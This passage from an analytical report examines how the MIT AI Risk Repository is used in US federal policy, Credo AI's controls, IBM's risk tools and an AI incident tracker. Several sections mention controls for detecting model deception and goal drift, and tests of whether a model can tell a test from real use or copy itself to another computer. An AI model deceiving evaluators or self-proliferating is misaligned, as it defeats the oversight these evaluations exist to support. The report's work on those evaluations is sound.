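| Inequality and jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
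| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 5% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 11% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0% | n/a |

The average federal document mentions just under 4 of the 24 subdomains, about half as many as the average framework in the repository. That isn't surprising, since a law usually has a narrower purpose than a survey of risks.

Some of the contrasts with the frameworks are larger. About half of the frameworks include AI pursuing its own goals, but only 38 federal documents (6 per cent) do, and ten of those cover it well. Competitive dynamics appear in 21 per cent of frameworks and 37 per cent of federal documents. Some of that difference may be spurious, because a model prone to false positives could easily count a bill that urges America to win the AI race but doesn't treat the race as a danger.

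The results partly support TechTarget's argument. Security leads the table, and federal documents hardly cover jobs or the concentration of power. But TechTarget also lists transparency and fairness as neglected. Federal documents that mention transparency are more likely to cover it well than those that mention attacks on AI systems are to cover the attacks well. The rate for unfair discrimination is almost as high; 43 per cent of the 87 documents that mention it cover it well.

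In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) reached a similar conclusion about economic risks. Franklin scored 21 governance instruments against 29 risk subcategories and found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The average score was 0.64 out of 3. Franklin gave the top score only to instruments with enforcement mechanisms, whereas a document can get the top score on the MIT map without them if it describes its measures in enough detail.

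Neither set of numbers measures how well the law protects people. The 684 documents include bills that never passed, and every document counts equally. A section of a flood-forecasting act about a hydrology research fellowship, with AI as a possible research topic, has the same weight as a major executive order. AGORA also typically leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it. For example, an employer who uses software to discriminate may break an anti-discrimination law that doesn't mention algorithms.

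### Is finance neglected?

Hung and colleagues combined the map with the expert survey to see whether federal documents concentrate on the sectors that experts consider most vulnerable. For each risk and sector, they converted the experts' vulnerability rating from a scale of 1 to 5 into one from 0 to 1, and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector:

divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − sector share

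If experts rate a sector 5 for some risk, and 30 per cent of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the divergence is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. To get one score per sector, Hung and colleagues squared the divergences for all 24 risks, averaged them and took the square root.

Finance has the largest gap between rated vulnerability and coverage in the documents. Its median vulnerability rating was the maximum for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention it, compared with 415 for national security and 392 for public administration.

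The subtraction is hard to interpret because a vulnerability rating and a share of documents measure different things. A sector with the top rating would have to appear in every document on a risk to score zero. Squaring also removes the minus signs, so getting more attention than its rating implies raises a sector's score just as getting less does. Hung and colleagues accept that the two quantities aren't directly comparable and advise using the scores only to rank sectors.

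A second version also accounts for how well the documents cover each risk in each sector. It replaces the sector share with the square root of share × adjusted depth, where depth is the proportion of documents with good coverage, adjusted so that it never falls below 0.1. If, in the example above, 40 per cent of the documents that mention both the risk and the sector have good coverage, the adjusted depth is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. The square root of 0.30 × 0.46 is 0.37, and the divergence falls to 0.63. Hung and colleagues chose this formula because it penalises sectors that many documents mention superficially or that only a few treat in detail, so depth only partly offsets a lack of breadth. Finance and health care still have the largest gaps.

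Finance and health care are both heavily regulated, but AGORA omits general laws such as the rules for banks and hospitals. Hung and colleagues point this out, and argue that AI may still create problems those rules don't fully address, such as decisions nobody can explain. Finance is therefore a sensible place to look for gaps, but a regulator would have to read the banking rules to find out whether there are any.

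In their most striking example, they report that only 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention finance. But their table of counts swaps the definitions of the fraud subdomain and the cyberattacks and weapons subdomain. If the model followed the definitions rather than the names, the 20 per cent refers to documents on cyberattacks and weapons.

### Would shared terms make better rules?

Slattery and colleagues argue that a common set of categories could make vague legal terms more concrete and help countries write compatible rules. They quote the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which called shared terminologies and taxonomies "essential" for managing AI risk in an interoperable way. Saeri and colleagues make a similar case for mitigations, arguing that governments and companies have to coordinate.

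The first part of the argument is plausible when officials are drafting rules. An official who has written "developers must manage privacy risks" could use the subdomains to see the different risks the phrase might cover, then specify which ones the rule addresses. A decent list is enough for this, even without agreement between countries.

The finished law would still need its own definitions. The repository defines unfair discrimination as unequal treatment by AI, "often based on race, gender, or other sensitive characteristics", that leads to unfair outcomes. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre explains that different treatment can be justified, as when a medical system accounts for differences between men and women. Australian law prohibits unfair treatment in certain areas of public life if it is based on a protected attribute, such as age or disability. A court has to decide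 whether a case meets those conditions, and the repository's quoted phrase would not help it much.

One risk can also fall under several laws with different tests. For an AI system that isn't secure enough, the same guidance lists directors' duties, privacy law, rules for critical infrastructure, negligence and online safety law. Privacy law asks whether an organisation took reasonable steps to protect personal information, while negligence requires a duty of care and harm caused by breaching it. Merging these laws under one heading would lose distinctions that matter to the people involved. The European Union's AI Act is harder still to match with a list of harms, because many of its requirements for high-risk systems are duties on providers, such as keeping technical documentation and arranging human oversight.

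Governments can make rules compatible without sharing a vocabulary. The Australian guidance keeps its own categories and comes with a crosswalk, a table that matches its practices to others. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditors, has a crosswalk to 18 outside frameworks. The repository could be a useful common reference for such tables because it already links 74 frameworks. But a crosswalk's reliability depends on the coding behind it, and the Queensland and MIT researchers have not yet tested whether independent coders would agree. The mix-up over fraud and cyberattacks shows that even a project involving several of the repository's authors can attach a shared label to the wrong definition.

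A more basic objection is that a government can know the name of a risk without knowing what to do about it. Suppose an official learns from the map that only nine federal documents mention multi-agent risks. The right response could be a new law, a testing requirement, research funding, or nothing if existing law already covers the likely harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that policymakers use its mitigation catalogue to consider the range of policy tools. The catalogue would supply some options, but it has no data on which of them work.

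Nobody seems to have tested the claim about shared vocabulary directly, though a first test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could ask two groups of officials to review the same draft rule, giving only one the taxonomy, and have lawyers judge which group found more real ambiguities. That would show whether the categories improve a draft, which is easier to measure than whether the resulting law prevents harm.

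## Have the taxonomies helped safety researchers, developers and auditors?

The AI Risk Repository has given people who build tools for managing AI risk a ready-made list to work from. The best-documented cases are products from Credo AI and IBM, and a project that classifies real incidents. These cases provide little evidence about whether the repository helps researchers design technical tests.

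### From a risk to a control

*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) comes from Credo AI, which makes software that companies use to govern their AI systems. It draws on the repository, NIST's risk management framework and IBM's AI Risk Atlas for its 50 risk scenarios, and sets out 42 controls to address those risks.

Eisenberg and colleagues' appendix gives sources for 36 of the 50 scenarios. It cites the repository for 29, IBM for 19 and NIST for 14, with some overlap. It cites only the repository for 12 scenarios, including emotional dependence on AI, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. The repository's contribution is probably slightly larger, because two scenarios without a source, on false information and on fraud, have the same names as its subdomains. Counting them would bring the total with a source to 38, the number that they say they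 derived from existing taxonomies.

So Credo AI gained a set of risks to society that industry lists mostly cover briefly. It still had to add some operational risks itself, such as trouble connecting an AI system to a company's existing software, because Eisenberg and colleagues found none of this kind in any of the lists they used.

One of the twelve scenarios is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which they took almost word for word from subdomain 7.1. Saeri and colleagues note that the framework maps this scenario to CONTROL-037, the alignment check discussed earlier. That control requires a company to test whether an AI system keeps its intended goals, monitor it for drift, and look for deception, partly by examining the model's internal workings.

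The company then has to turn the control into specific tasks and keep evidence that it has done them. This is fairly easy for CONTROL-001, on access to AI systems, where the tasks include setting up secure logins and the evidence includes login records. It is much harder for CONTROL-037. The repository helped Credo AI identify the risk that a model is deceptive but didn't provide a test for it, and no standard product can certify that a model isn't deceptive.

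Eisenberg and colleagues assume that each control noticeably reduces the risks linked to it, but don't measure by how much. They validated their work mostly by interviewing colleagues and comparing it with Colorado's AI law. The comparison showed that a control for reporting incidents was missing, so they added one.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) calls Eisenberg and colleagues' governance scheme the most operationally mature its author knows of, but objects that a control can match the right regulation while nobody enforces it. Although the author is promoting a complementary scheme, the objection is sound, and Eisenberg and colleagues themselves write that independent evaluation remains critical.

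Credo AI has since released a larger Harmonized Controls Framework, with more than 80 risk scenarios and 100 controls. In a testimonial on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, Eisenberg says the repository provided a "structured starting point" and the group's mitigation taxonomy informed how the controls were arranged. This is somewhat circular, because his earlier 42 controls were among the 831 mitigations used to build that taxonomy.

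### IBM's links between lists

IBM's AI Risk Atlas grew out of a white paper by the company's AI Ethics Board, and its categories didn't come from the repository. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by whether they arise in the model's training data, while the model processes a request, in its output, or outside the technology.

They use the repository in Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that connects IBM's list of risks to others, including NIST's and one from OWASP, a software security organisation. The tools store every list in the same data format, and separate files record how risks in different lists relate to each other. Software then combines the lists and these links into a network that also includes measures against the risks. A language model can read a description of a planned AI system and suggest which risks apply.

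This mostly benefits IBM's users. A company that has sorted its AI systems by the repository's categories could keep those categories and still use IBM's tools, for instance to find a program that detects biased output. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, which is also part of Nexus, points out that IBM's arrangement suits developers but is harder to compare with regulations, because regulators organise risks by the harm they do. The repository's domains are closer to the regulators' arrangement.

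Risks linked across two lists aren't necessarily the same. IBM's page on hallucination, for example, links to "confabulation" in NIST's list and "overreliance" in OWASP's. Confabulation is another name for hallucination, but overreliance is a mistake by the user. The repository puts false information and overreliance in different domains, so anyone who treats all linked risks as synonyms would merge risks that the Queensland and MIT researchers separated.

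### Sorting real incidents

The AI Incident Tracker applies the taxonomies to past events. Simon Mylius developed it while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and he now leads it as a member of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's core team. The tracker began partly as outside use of the repository and is now one of the group's own projects.

The tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original process:

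1. A language model reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms, and assigns codes from the Causal and Domain Taxonomies.
2. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of each harm. It sees only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.
3. The tool stores a short reason for each decision, so that people can investigate mistakes.

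Mylius added the severity scale because the Domain Taxonomy has no categories for death and injury, financial loss or damage to property. The scale began with ten types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now has 13, with psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse added. It rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

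Malicious use is the domain with the most incidents, followed by AI system safety, then discrimination and toxicity. The vast majority of malicious use incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that people or AI systems caused about half of all incidents intentionally, and that 2 per cent occurred before deployment.

These results differ from the literature in the repository, where fraud has about as many entries as cyberattacks and weapons, or as disinformation and surveillance. A safety team that judged types of misuse by their number of entries would therefore underrate fraud, at least relative to how often people report it. But incident counts are no better a guide to rare catastrophes, which might not appear in the data until one had happened.

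### How well does the model agree with people?

In a pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on an answer for each. The team compared the classifications from eight language models with those answers.

The reviewers often disagreed about severity. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.31. They agreed more on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, with a weighted kappa of 0.56, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on these. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five classifications, which include cause, domain and subdomain.

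The team revised the instructions and tested them on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. With so few incidents, one different answer changes agreement on domain or subdomain by ten percentage points.

The comparison also favours the models, because the human level measures how often the reviewers agreed with each other, while a model is scored against their joint answer. Suppose the reviewers agree on six incidents out of ten and settle the other four by adopting each reviewer's answer twice. Each reviewer then matches the joint answer on eight. A model that matches it on seven would exceed the human level of six but do worse than either reviewer.

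According to the tracker's pages, the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other. The pages cite an article that the Initiative still lists as forthcoming, and elsewhere on its site the Initiative writes that it has not completed a systematic validation study. The claim presumably rests on the pilot. TIME, which has used the tracker to report on AI incidents, also wrote that the approach "has yet to be fully validated". In spot checks in 2025, Mylius estimated that the severity ratings for about 20 per cent of incidents were one or two points away from a human's.

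The choice of model and instructions can affect the published results. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 35 per cent of incidents were in the EU's high-risk category, compared with 26 per cent now. Even if no new incidents were high-risk, the database would have had to grow by at least a third for them alone to explain the fall. The model has probably reclassified some old incidents too. The Initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model, so the shares may change again.

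It also suggests letting the model score how relevant every category is, instead of choosing one. If a criminal used a false news story to defraud people, for example, the record could then show both the fraud and the false information.

### Which incidents get reported?

Even a perfect classifier would reproduce the database's biases, because members of the public and experts submit the reports voluntarily. Several recent incidents on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page concern arrests or trials, which prosecutors announce and journalists cover. A rejected job applicant may never learn that biased software was responsible, so the incident may go unreported.

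Another recent entry describes an Australian patient whose medical record falsely listed psychedelic mushroom use after an AI system transcribed her appointment. She discovered the error, and a broadcaster reported it. Other patients may have similar errors in records they never read.

Reports can also arrive long after the incident. In October 2024 a man stabbed three young children in Zürich. The database lists a report from September 2026, when he was about to stand trial and the indictment described his use of ChatGPT in planning the attack. Counts for recent years may therefore rise as more cases are reported.

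*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that some uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity or technical details is unavoidable. A better language model can't resolve this uncertainty when the missing facts aren't in any report.

Trends need the same caution. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. That fall doesn't show that AI systems failed less often. If 40 of 100 reported incidents were such failures in one year and 60 of 300 in another, the share would drop from 40% to 20% even though the number of failures rose. Journalists may also have stopped covering ordinary chatbot mistakes once these were no longer news.

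Companies are also selective about what they disclose. In its Organizational AI Risk Review, the Initiative assesses how organisations respond to AI risks. The 29 companies in Saeri's study that reported no mitigations may lack safeguards, or may have safeguards they don't publish.

### Citations and actual use

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its work has been cited more than 360 times, including in the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports. It doesn't say which citation index it used, when it did the count, or how many of the citations are to the repository rather than to its other projects.

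The citation total also combines very different uses. Eisenberg and colleagues adopted much of the repository's list, while Bagehorn and colleagues name it as one of several lists to connect. Each paper would normally add one citation, as would a paper that mentioned the repository once in its introduction.

The Initiative says researchers and evaluators use its taxonomies to develop evaluations and find neglected risks. Its selected examples are Credo AI's controls, open-source risk tools, a governance toolkit, a comparison of companies' safety frameworks and the mapping of incidents. None of these is a benchmark or a test of a model. Better evidence would be a paper whose authors say they chose a test because the repository revealed a gap in existing tests.

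### A checklist is not a test

Subdomain 7.2, on dangerous capabilities, shows how the repository can and can't help someone plan such a test. Eisenberg and colleagues adopted it as a single scenario covering eight capabilities: deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A team that already tests for cyberattacks and weapons might spend a few minutes reading the list and realise that it has never checked whether its model can copy itself to other computers.

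The team also needs a threat model to design the test. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, how the AI would contribute, and what steps would lead to the harm. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from the repository.

| Capability | What a test might ask |
|---|---|
| Weapons development | Do novices get further with the model than with a search engine? |
| Cyber-offence | Can the model break into a protected practice network? |
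| Situational awareness | Can the model tell a test from real use? |
| Self-proliferation | Can the model copy itself to another computer and keep running there? |

A reassuring test result for one capability may provide no evidence about the others. Even "weapons development" is too broad for a single test, since nerve agents and viruses require different expertise, and a model that barely helps a trained chemist might help a novice much more.

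Eisenberg and colleagues' controls let each company decide how demanding its tests should be. CONTROL-022 requires attempts to make a system misbehave, and CONTROL-021 requires thresholds for its capabilities, but neither specifies a pass mark. That is reasonable for controls meant to suit many companies, but two companies could adopt the same controls and run tests of very different difficulty.

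Users can find more detail in the roughly 75 entries in subdomain 7.2 and in the original documents, which the entries cite by page. Some of those documents, such as Shevlane and colleagues' paper on extreme risks, discuss model evaluation directly. The repository is therefore a good index for someone designing a test, although its categories are too broad to specify one.

Auditors face a similar problem. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, no open taxonomy is detailed enough for audits and also shows how auditors apply it. This claim is self-interested, because the paper offers its own taxonomy to fill the gap, but the example of dangerous capabilities supports it. Splitting subdomain 7.2 into eight parts would make relevant entries easier to find, but evaluators would still have to choose the attackers, tasks and pass marks.
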